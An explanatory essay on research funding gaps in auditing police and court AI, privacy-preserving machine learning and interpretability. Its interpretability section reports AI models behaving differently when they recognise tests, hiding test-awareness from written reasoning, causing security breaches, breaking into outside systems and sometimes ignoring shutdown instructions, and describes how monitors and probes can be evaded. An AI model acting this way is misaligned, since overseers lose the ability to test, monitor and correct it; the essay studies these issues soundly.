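Britain has put much more money into deploying AI. Early in 2026 the government announced a national center to help all 43 police forces in England and Wales adopt it. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) put the program at more than £115 million over three years for developing, testing and rolling out tools. In a letter, another minister, Katz (2026), promised rigorous tests before officers used any tool in their work.

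When the center opened in June, its budget was smaller than the earlier £115 million. The UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* lists £75 million for the center over three years, as part of a £140 million package that also includes 40 more live facial recognition units. The announcement doesn't mention the £115 million, so the center's budget may have shrunk, or some of the money may now go to other parts of the package. The government promised independent tests for accuracy and bias but didn't say how much it would spend on them.

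| Program | Money | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Justice call | $2.5 million, for projects of up to five years | Research on AI in criminal justice, including audits |
| UK PoliceAI center | £75 million over three years | Developing, testing and spreading police AI tools |
| UK police AI package, including the center | £140 million over three years | The center, facial recognition units and other technology |

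The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because the two countries have different police systems and some of the £75 million will pay for tests. There is no US figure for deployment to compare with the $2.5 million, because American agencies buy their own AI tools out of thousands of separate budgets and nobody has added up what they spend.

*England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes a project called Probable Futures that mapped 70 uses of AI in policing, prosecution, prisons and probation. At least 27 of the tools were in active use, and a similar number had been trialled. If an audit cost £150,000 on average, auditing 27 active tools would cost about £4 million, or roughly 5% of PoliceAI's budget. The £150,000 is a guess, but even at three times that price, the audits would take only about a sixth of the budget.

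Some of the newer tools will cost more to audit than COMPAS did. About 40% of those in the Probable Futures map use generative AI for at least one task, such as summarizing documents. One of the project's researchers told Statewatch that such a tool could add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger. Matching scores to arrests can't reveal that error, so an auditor would have to compare a large sample of summaries with the original statements and then work out whether the differences affected decisions to charge people.

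Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, counted 45 AI tools in or near the UK's courts and legal services. Only three were in criminal law, so the review mainly offers a comparison from civil justice. Seven of the 45 tools had a public evaluation, one had an evaluation under way and 37 had none. Of the 27 tools already in live use, 22 had none. Some organizations may have tested their tools privately, but outsiders can't learn from unpublished results.

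The existing evaluations were often not independent. Governments carried out three of the seven on tools they had developed, and a vendor commissioned another. Sargeant also found no study of what happened to people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. The nearest example came from Australia, where researchers tested software that sends requests for free legal help to the right team. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people.

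### Shouldn't the buyers pay?

A police force that buys software arguably ought to pay for testing it, just as a hospital pays to check a new scanner. Taxpayers shouldn't need a charity to find out whether their police are using a faulty product. The principle is good, but it works badly when many small agencies buy the same tools.

According to New Statesman, each British police force has largely decided for itself which AI tools to buy and how to test them. Suppose 20 forces use the same program and one of them spends £150,000 on an audit. If it publishes the results, the other 19 can use them without paying, so every force has a reason to wait for another to go first. If it keeps the results private, several forces may pay for the same audit, and the public still won't see what they found.

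A national buyer could solve much of this problem. PoliceAI will have a laboratory to test commercial products and compare how they perform in British policing, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. If the laboratory does this well and publishes the results, a foundation that paid for the same tests would mostly be replacing public money.

But PoliceAI also exists to get AI into use quickly. Statewatch quotes Andy Marsh, head of the College of Policing, which hosts the center, as saying that it should evaluate tools rigorously and then "spread them like wildfire through policing." A center with that goal has a reason to go easy on a popular tool. It also has more reason to test products before forces buy them than to study what happened to people afterwards. Outside money would probably add the most by funding audits whose results the buyer would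 rather not know.

The National Institute of Justice's grants are poorly suited to auditing criminal justice algorithms. The institute wants strong collaboration between researchers and the agencies they study, with letters of support where appropriate. Collaboration gives researchers data they couldn't otherwise get and makes an agency more likely to use the results. But a sheriff who suspects a tool is unfair and wants to keep using it can decline to take part. ProPublica didn't need a partner agency because it could get data through a public records request.

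### Audits that nobody has to act on

Even a good audit may change very little. Less than two months after ProPublica published its COMPAS findings, Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep using the score in sentencing. The court required reports to judges to carry warnings, including one that some studies had raised questions about the treatment of minority defendants, but a judge can read that warning and still give the same sentence.

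Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of facial recognition had more effect, since the companies they tested improved their products. Those companies had an easier problem because they could train their software on a wider range of faces and make it better for some people without making it worse for others. Northpointe couldn't have fixed COMPAS that way, because equal false positive rates would have meant giving up something else. Somebody has to decide which errors a court should accept, and an auditor has no authority to make that decision.

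Voluntary rules don't seem to be enough. According to Statewatch, William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras in England and Wales, said his office found "no evidence" of forces following the national model for decisions about buying technology. The government promised a first version of a public register of police AI tools by autumn 2026, but it seems not to have appeared by the start of December. Forces won't be legally required to complete the register, and they may be able to leave out details for reasons such as commercial secrecy.

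Several bodies have proposed stronger measures. According to Northumbria University, which leads the Probable Futures project, the project team recommends compulsory public registers and independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition. In October 2026 the Law Commission of Ontario finished a study of AI in Canadian criminal justice. Its *Project Overview* lists 29 recommendations, including a public register, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. The commission also wants accused people and their lawyers to have a real chance to challenge AI in court. That would give audits some force even without a new regulator, because a defense lawyer could use a published error rate to question the evidence.

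Some of these changes need new laws, but funders don't have to wait for them. Legislators who want to set a maximum error rate need to know the error rates of today's tools, and a supervisory body would need trained auditors from its first day. On November 25, the British Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether police technology is delivering the benefits its supporters promised and what safeguards it needs (*New inquiry*, 2026). The committee is taking written evidence until February 3, which is too soon to carry out a new audit.

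## Is privacy-preserving machine learning neglected?

Privacy research has a better commercial case than audits of court software, because a company can build a better product if it can learn from private messages without reading them. Google, Apple and Intel put money into such methods. Whether privacy research is underfunded therefore depends on the method and on whose data it protects.

Removing names from data doesn't protect people well. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy (DP-SGD Explained)* (Rathi, 2021) gives the example of Netflix, which replaced customers' names with random IDs before releasing their film ratings. Researchers still identified people by matching the ratings with public reviews on IMDb. AI models can also expose personal data, because they memorize some of their training data and can repeat it to strangers.

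### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records, then imagine the same training without one patient's record. For every possible result, the method guarantees that

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

and the same limit holds with the two probabilities swapped. The number e is about 2.718. Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy, and delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

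When ε is 1, adding one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. If a model trained without Ana's record had a 1% chance of stating that she has diabetes, adding her record could raise that chance to 2.7%, ignoring δ. The limit is 7.4% when ε is 2 and more than 99.9% when ε is 8. These are worst cases, and a model with an ε of 8 may leak very little in practice, but the mathematical guarantee at that level is weak.

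The usual way to train a model privately adds two steps to ordinary training, in which software takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one, and applies the average. A gradient is the set of small changes to the model's numbers that would make it fit that example better. Private training first clips each gradient, shrinking any that exceed a set length. If the limit is 1 and an unusual example produces a gradient of length 5, the software divides it by 5. It then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. Since no example can change the sum by more than 1, noise of about that size makes it hard to tell whether any one example was in the batch.

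The noise needed to hide one example is the same size in a batch of 500 as in a batch of 500,000, so it distorts the larger batch much less. Organizations with enormous datasets can therefore get privacy with less loss of accuracy than small ones.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. To train a phone keyboard's model, for example, a server sends the current version to several thousand phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its owner's typing and sends back the changes to the model. The server averages these changes, updates the model and sends it to another group of phones. This process can repeat for thousands of rounds.

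Keeping the text on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy. The model changes that the phone sends back come from what the owner typed, so someone who sees them may be able to work out some of the text. The finished model may also memorize a rare phrase. Google began using federated learning for its Gboard keyboard in 2017 but added formal differential privacy guarantees only in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

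Engineers can also hide each phone's changes from the server. In a simple version, two phones agree on a random number. One adds it to its changes, and the other subtracts it from its own. The server sees two meaningless results, but when it adds them, the random number cancels out. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) warns that such methods are hard to run at large scale and vulnerable to fake participants. A dishonest operator could group one real phone with thousands of fake ones, subtract the fake contributions and recover the real one.

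### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on data it can't read. A patient could encrypt a question about a rash, send it to a medical chatbot and decrypt the answer at home, and the company running the chatbot would see neither.

Running a language model on encrypted data is extremely slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly small model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. One pass through the model took 366 seconds on an NVIDIA H100, a powerful AI chip, compared with a small fraction of a second without encryption. An earlier method took 1,652 seconds. The system protects the user's words but not the model's weights, which the server holds unencrypted.

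Generating a reply takes even longer. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544 for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Processing the prompt took another 4,630 seconds, so a 20-token reply would take more than four hours in total.

Confidential computing is much faster. The chip keeps data in a sealed area, often called a secure enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. It also produces a signed record of the software it is running, which a user's device can check before sending any data. The sealed area can also protect a model's weights from theft.

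Estimates of the slowdown from confidential computing vary with the chip and the setup. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that H100 chips processed 4–8% less text. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21–30% longer. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration and 30–40% with standard software. That study is from Confidential.ai, apparently a vendor of such systems, so its low figure needs independent confirmation. Still, running models with these techniques no longer involves the dramatic loss of efficiency that Watney told Congress in 2023 was typical.

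Enclaves still require users to trust that the chip maker has not made a mistake, whereas homomorphic encryption relies on mathematics. Researchers have found ways to learn secrets from enclaves by observing signs such as timing and memory use.

### What companies pay for

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). Training used 2,048 of Google's AI chips and kept epsilon, the limit on privacy loss, to at most 2. To test for memorization, the researchers gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorized text, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had repeated some.

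The privacy came at a high cost in accuracy:

| Test (score, %) | VaultGemma, private | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose a sensible ending | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy: school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Social IQA: everyday social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA: general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judged VaultGemma's performance to be similar to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma used the data and methods of the older Gemma 2, so some of its gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's better training methods rather than from privacy.

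The guarantee is also narrower than it sounds, because the epsilon of 2 covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. Some documents appeared up to seven times in the training mix, and each copy counted separately. For a short document with seven copies, the guarantee could weaken to an epsilon of about 14, which is almost no guarantee. Someone whose address appears on hundreds of web pages has even less protection.

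Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained an existing model on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were new to it, then asked it to write articles on some of the same topics. Software checked each claim against the real article. On AI topics, 37.7% of claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with an epsilon of 16, and 31.6% with a stricter epsilon of 8. The model had scored 32.9% before this training, so at the stricter setting it seems to have learned nothing useful about AI topics.

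The drop at an epsilon of 16 was small enough to be chance, but human graders saw the same pattern. In the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of claims after ordinary training and 32% after private training. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a privately trained model learns a fact only after it appears several times in training. This is expected, since private training is designed to hide anything that appears only once, but it is a serious problem for a medical model that has to cover rare diseases. The experiment used a model from 2021, chosen because its training data is public, so newer models might lose less.

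For simpler products, the overhead is small enough that companies use these methods every day. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes Google's new way of training Gboard. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it to enclaves, which can decrypt it only for programs that Google has listed in a public log. The researchers still call this federated learning because Google redefined the term in 2024 around people's control over their data.

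In a test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model from the new system helped people type as well as the existing model did. It took three weeks to train instead of two months and used a third as much of the privacy budget. This budget is a running total of how much training could reveal, measured on a different scale from epsilon. With delta at one in 10 billion, a standard formula converts the change to a fall in epsilon from about 8.3 to 4.7, which is a real improvement but less than a threefold one. The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million adjustable numbers, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

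Apple uses differential privacy to learn from data that it says it won't collect. For Genmoji, which makes custom emoji from written requests, Apple polls phones whose owners have opted in to find out whether a certain phrase has appeared on them. Each phone sometimes sends a random answer. Suppose the answer is correct 73% of the time and reversed otherwise, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1. If the phrase has appeared on 10% of a million phones, about 315,000 will send a yes, compared with 269,000 if it has appeared on none. Apple can use the difference to estimate how many phones the phrase has appeared on, but it can't tell whether any single answer is correct.

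Apple applies a similar method to email. It writes artificial messages, and phones send back noisy reports of which ones most resemble their owners' real emails. Apple can then test and improve its summaries without collecting the real emails. In 2026 it extended its private cloud service to Google's data centers, where the service runs on NVIDIA's confidential computing chips, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*.

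Neither company publishes a budget for this work. But these products have millions of users and both companies keep improving the technology, so a charity that paid for a better keyboard model would probably make no difference.

### What governments pay for

Government programs are much smaller. In 2022 and 2023, the American and British governments ran joint prize challenges worth about $1.6 million for methods that could detect financial crime or predict infections without pooling sensitive data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) then started a program on privacy-preserving data sharing. According to NSF, the first round gave 10 teams $10.4 million over three years, or about $350,000 per team per year. Biometric Update's *US science foundation to award $23M for ‘privacy-preserving’ tech* had reported that the agency expected to make 26 awards worth $23 million. The remaining awards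 may have been made later rather than cut.

The program partly carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which directed NSF to help government bodies adopt privacy methods. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the program has survived at least in part. NSF lists a $760,000 award that runs until September 2027, partly for a database that people can search without revealing what they are looking for.

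Intel and Broadcom helped fund the first round, and the program favors teams with industry partners. This should help the research reach users, but it may also steer money toward problems that companies already want to solve.

Defense money has had a clearer effect. DARPA started paying for homomorphic encryption chips about five years ago, when the method was too slow for almost any customer. Intel's Heracles chip, which came out of that program, does the method's basic arithmetic 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than one of Intel's server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. The encrypted chatbots above already ran on H100s, which are much faster at this work than a server processor, so Heracles would speed them up far less.

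Heracles is still a prototype, but Techstrong.it reports that several startups are developing similar chips. Another contractor, Duality Technologies, received $14.5 million for chip research and has built commercial software based on earlier DARPA projects. Public money seems to have attracted private money rather than replaced it, so encryption chips need public money less than they did five years ago.

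### Shared tools and small datasets

Google has released a good deal of free privacy software, even though economic theory predicts that companies will neglect software anyone can use for free. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes a free toolkit for private training that Google used to build VaultGemma. Google also published VaultGemma's weights and the server code for one of its private analytics systems. A company can gain from giving such tools away, because outsiders find mistakes in them and new employees arrive knowing how to use them.

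These tools suit Google's needs best, though. The toolkit works within Google's programming framework, and *JAX-Privacy* warns that adding it to existing training software is hard to do correctly. A small error, such as clipping the average gradient instead of each person's, can ruin the privacy guarantee without any visible fault. A company can also stop maintaining its free software whenever it chooses. A modest grant for independent maintenance and testing could be useful, but nobody has shown that the main tools are short of money now.

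The case for neglect is stronger for public-sector data, where some of the work has no commercial buyer. The US Census Bureau, for example, had to develop its own system to add noise to the 2020 census results. Many hospitals, schools and local governments can't do the same, and their datasets are small. Gboard can hide one person among 17.8 million uploads, but a clinic with 3,000 patients would need so much noise that its model might be useless.

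Research on private training with a few thousand records would help these organizations a great deal and Google very little. Several clinics could also train a model together, but they would need lawyers, common data formats and staff to run the system, and no clinic has much reason to pay for all the others. The National Science Foundation's program meets part of the need by covering health and transportation data, but $10.4 million over three years is little for a whole country's public data.

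### Letting outsiders test a model

Privacy methods could also solve one of the problems that ProPublica faced with COMPAS. Northpointe wouldn't reveal how it calculated its scores, and a court may not want to hand over defendants' records. With confidential computing, the company could put its formula in an enclave, the court could add the records, and an auditor could add a test that everyone had approved. The enclave would release only the error rates, so the auditor would never see the formula and the company would never see the records.

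The same approach could let a government test a frontier lab's unreleased model without taking a copy, or let the lab run a government's secret questions about weapons on the model without learning what they are. Watney also suggested research on how to prove facts about a model to outsiders, for example that its training data didn't include a certain person's records.

Companies already pay for some outside checks. Google lets anyone read the programs that can process Gboard uploads, and Apple promises to publish all the software for its private cloud and give security researchers access to working machines. These checks help a company win customers by testing whether it keeps its privacy promises, but they can't reveal whether the model gives worse answers to Black patients or helps people make weapons. A company gains much less from inviting outsiders to look for those faults.

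The two kinds of check are technically similar, as Google's own research shows. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) explains how Google studies what people do with AI features on their phones. Inside an enclave, a language model sorts transcripts into categories, and Google's analysts see only noisy totals. USENIX conference slides from 2026 give an epsilon of 1 per user for one part of the system. Outside researchers could use the same method to count how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a lonely teenager's dependence on it. The obstacle is that the company decides which questions to ask.

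This makes outside testing the part of the field that companies are least likely to fund. The evidence is mostly about incentives, since nobody seems to have counted what governments and charities already spend on such testing. Outside testing might also need less money than the experts' low tractability rating for confidential computing suggests. O'Brien and colleagues asked about the whole field, including expensive security engineering, while a trial audit could be run on existing chips, which can be rented.

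### Does more privacy make AI safer?

Better privacy prevents some harms directly, such as a chatbot repeating a patient's history, but it can also help companies collect more data. To train a Japanese keyboard model, Google's new system gathered data from 17.8 million phones in about six days, compared with 8.5 million phones in 38 days under the old system. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Privacy in an AI World Should be the Default Not a Feature*, an executive recommends secure enclaves for retraining models on fresh user data, which many companies would otherwise hesitate to use.

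Whether this is bad depends on what the model does. Differential privacy keeps a company from learning much about one person, but not about people in general. A company could use it to discover that people who type certain phrases at night are likely to gamble, then show casino ads to everyone who types them, including those who refused to share their data. By contrast, more data for a keyboard model mostly means fewer typing mistakes. A better algorithm can't settle this, so funders may want to ask what a method will be used for before they pay for it.

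Privacy protections can also hinder investigations. Apple's private cloud keeps no record of a request after answering it and gives Apple's own engineers no special access. That protects users from spying, but it leaves little to examine if the AI gives someone dangerous advice. With homomorphic encryption, a company couldn't detect a request for help with a weapon unless it also ran its safety checks on the encrypted text, which would add to the already enormous amount of computation required.

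Daly and colleagues explain that, even with Google's public log, a program's author can keep the processing of each user's data secret. Outsiders can still confirm that the privacy guarantee holds, but they can't see everything the program does with what people typed. Researchers could design systems that let an authorized investigator examine a few cases while everyone else's data stays hidden. Companies have little reason to build that feature unless a regulator or a large customer demands it.

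## Is interpretability still neglected?

Critch's forecast that interpretability would become much less neglected by 2030 is already coming true, at least in funding. In February 2026 Goodfire, a startup that makes tools for looking inside AI models, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Later that year OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion. But in December Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, moved away from its old goal of fully explaining networks. The field as a whole no longer looks short of money, though parts of it may be.

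### How researchers look inside a model

When a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. Researchers with access to the model can record every activation, so the hard part is working out what the activations mean.

A probe checks for one idea that researchers have chosen in advance. Suppose a model has only three activations. They average (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) when the text makes it obvious that the model is in a safety test, and (0.1, 0.2, 0) in ordinary use. The difference, (0.8, 0, 0.4), is the direction that stands for "this is a test." If a new text produces activations of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), the probe multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

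0.7 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68

The test examples average 0.88 on this measure and the ordinary ones 0.08, so a score of 0.68 suggests the model is treating the new text as a test.

Probes take little compute, but their reliability depends on the examples used to train them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* points out that a model may represent cats as pets differently from cats in biology, so a probe trained on one kind of text can miss the other. If a developer penalizes a model during training whenever a probe detects an idea, the model may learn to represent the idea in a way the probe can't detect.

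Researchers can also change what a model does by adding or subtracting a direction, which they call steering. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted the direction that represents being in a test, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

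A sparse autoencoder looks for ideas that nobody has chosen in advance. Researchers had hoped that each of a network's neurons, its simple connected units, would stand for one idea, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that rewrites the activations, x, as a longer list of "features," f, most of which are zero at any moment. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

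‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, so the first term measures the error. The second term grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it, but these labels can mislead. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labeled "God" might also respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, and different teams that mapped the same model got different results.

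Circuit tracing maps how features inside a model affect one another. In research published in March 2025, Anthropic did this by replacing part of a model with a more readable substitute made of features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers swapped in the features for California, it answered Sacramento. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the explanation correctly predicted the effect of a change inside the model. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

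Newer tools translate activations directly into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy writes a description of some activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The second copy does worse if the description leaves out something important, so training favors informative descriptions. It doesn't directly reward accuracy, so researchers have to check the descriptions by other means. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, though it hadn't written anything about a test.

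### Where the money came from

Governments paid for some of the early work. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA ran a program on explainable AI that funded about a dozen teams, many of them at universities. The goal was to help people who relied on AI systems, such as military analysts, know when to trust them. A common method at the time highlighted the parts of a photo that most affected how a system labeled it. This can show that a system mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the background, but it doesn't explain how a language model plans a paragraph.

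A few people did most of the early interpretability research at the labs. Chris Olah worked on image-recognition networks with a small group at OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic in 2021. That December, his team there began publishing its language-model papers on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread. Open Philanthropy made interpretability one of four topics in a call for proposals the same year. Because so few people worked on it, even a modest grant could make a large difference.

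Interpretability research grew quickly after October 2023, when Anthropic reported that a sparse autoencoder had found readable features in a small model. Astral Codex Ten estimates that tens of millions of dollars went into the field. In 2024 the National Science Foundation gave $9 million to a project led by Northeastern University that lets outside researchers study the inner workings of large open models. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call for proposals in 2025 included several interpretability topics. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published that January, had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard, MIT and several nonprofits, so the research had spread well beyond one or two companies.

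Venture capital then increased the scale of funding. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025, including $1 million from Anthropic, which had never before invested directly in another startup. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million, nearly four times the total for Open Philanthropy's funding call. The two amounts aren't directly comparable, because investors expect a return and some of Goodfire's money will pay for building and selling products.

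The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* (2026) links OpenAI's interest in Goodfire to security breaches that OpenAI's AI had caused inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while its staff were trying to understand how the breaches had happened. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, a summary of that report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Goodfire turned down a sale because its managers thought they could earn more in the long run by selling to several AI developers.

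The US government also said it wanted more of this research. The White House plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI. It also proposed a hackathon for academics to test AI systems for transparency and security flaws. But the plan set no budget for either, and the federal research plan that was supposed to prioritize interpretability still seems to be unpublished. It is unclear how much new federal money followed.

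### Why companies started paying

Interpretability became more useful to the labs as their models became harder to supervise by other means. The simplest way to check a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. If this continues, developers will need to look at activations to catch problems that the text doesn't reveal.

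Labs also need to explain failures. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's interpretability team helped investigate. A company that knows why a model misbehaved can fix the cause instead of training away one example, and can tell customers and regulators what went wrong.

Political pressure has added to this demand. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other organizations to assess its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence. Goodfire will look for unexpected behavior during training and help OpenAI's researchers correct it, which could make training more efficient.

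Recruitment is probably another reason. Google DeepMind's team says many researchers find curiosity-driven science the most appealing work, and interpretability offers plenty of it. A lab that lets people publish such research can attract scientists who might otherwise stay at a university, and it keeps this hiring advantage even though its rivals can read the papers.

A foundation that paid for a better monitor for Claude or ChatGPT would probably change little, because the labs would build one anyway. That wasn't true in 2021, when nobody knew whether interpretability methods would ever help a company.

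### What Anthropic's change means

Anthropic's team long aimed to break a network into understandable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey says it now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic science on how models think and generalize. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, giving up complete reverse-engineering for problems where it could measure progress.

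These decisions may have opened a gap for public funders. A complete explanation of neural networks would be hard to sell, so it fits Nelson's description of the research that companies neglect. The benefits could be very large. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) describes how developers might weaken the parts of a model responsible for deception, or continuously monitor a deployed model for signs that someone has tricked it. Most of Lindsey's stated reasons concern urgent new uses for the team's skills. By contrast, a university doesn't have to investigate last month's security breach, so it has less reason to drop the long-term work.

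The labs may instead have reduced this work because it wasn't succeeding. Google DeepMind says its progress was disappointing. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and expected probes built from their features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Larger autoencoders found more features but still rebuilt the activations with significant error. Lindsey also reports that giving a complete account of a model has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though they aren't reliable enough to be its main protection.

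The evidence that sparse autoencoders have failed is stronger than the evidence that complete reverse-engineering has failed. Google DeepMind thinks sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but not useful enough to justify the effort the field put into them. It can't rule out that complete reverse-engineering would work with more time and money. Anthropic is still working on autoencoders, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version of them.

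In October Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, offered a reason for more optimism. One neuron in an image-recognition network had become a standard example of how networks jumble ideas together, because it responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it also responded to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a Doberman's face, and concluded that it detects pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), he then used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. About 70% had one main meaning. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons.

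With 500 neurons, the sampling error on that 70% is about four percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, since a label as broad as "pointed shapes" can cover a great deal. The essay also gives an estimate of about 90% for a newer model, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that knowing what each neuron does wouldn't show what neurons do together, and some combinations might be dangerous. Cammarata's employer also stands to gain if people believe models are easy to interpret.

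His result still matters to funders, because it came from a private company just as two large labs were cutting back on similar research. Venture capital may keep funding some of the long-term work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research during the talks with Goodfire. But a startup has to satisfy its customers, and if they mostly want monitors, it could make the same change as Anthropic.

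A government could reasonably pay a few teams to keep trying to explain networks completely, and judge them by whether their explanations predict things that simpler methods can't. The case for Watney's proposal, an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, looks weaker. When that project began, scientists already had a method for reading DNA and knew roughly how much there was to read, so more money bought more progress. Interpretability researchers don't yet agree on a method, or on what a complete explanation of a model would contain.

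### Did interpretability get too much of the safety budget?

Some critics think funders gave interpretability too much money even before the labs changed course. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They doubted that anyone could reduce a network with billions of parts to an explanation that a person could understand. They preferred to study and control models at a higher level, much as meteorologists study storms instead of individual molecules. If they are right, some talented researchers who spent years labeling features should have worked on something else.

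Google DeepMind's experience supports part of this criticism. In the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sparse autoencoders did no better than a steering direction derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. In another case, Google's Gemini model sometimes failed to comply with a shutdown instruction while solving math problems, which looked like self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that shutdown came first, it always complied.

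The usual reply is that partial understanding has already been useful. Steering revealed misbehavior in Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic's ordinary tests had missed, and text descriptions of activations helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In tests with deliberately misaligned models, AI agents that used these descriptions found the problem more often than agents without them. The exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden goal is weaker evidence. Google DeepMind notes that the teams could search a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents, so part of their success may have come from clever searching.

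Whether the critics are right about future spending depends largely on how long models' written reasoning stays informative. As long as a model writes down what it is about to do, reading that takes less work than using any probe. Recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this advantage is shrinking, so research on activations is probably worth more now than when the critics wrote. This is a stronger argument for funding monitors and investigations than for funding complete explanations.

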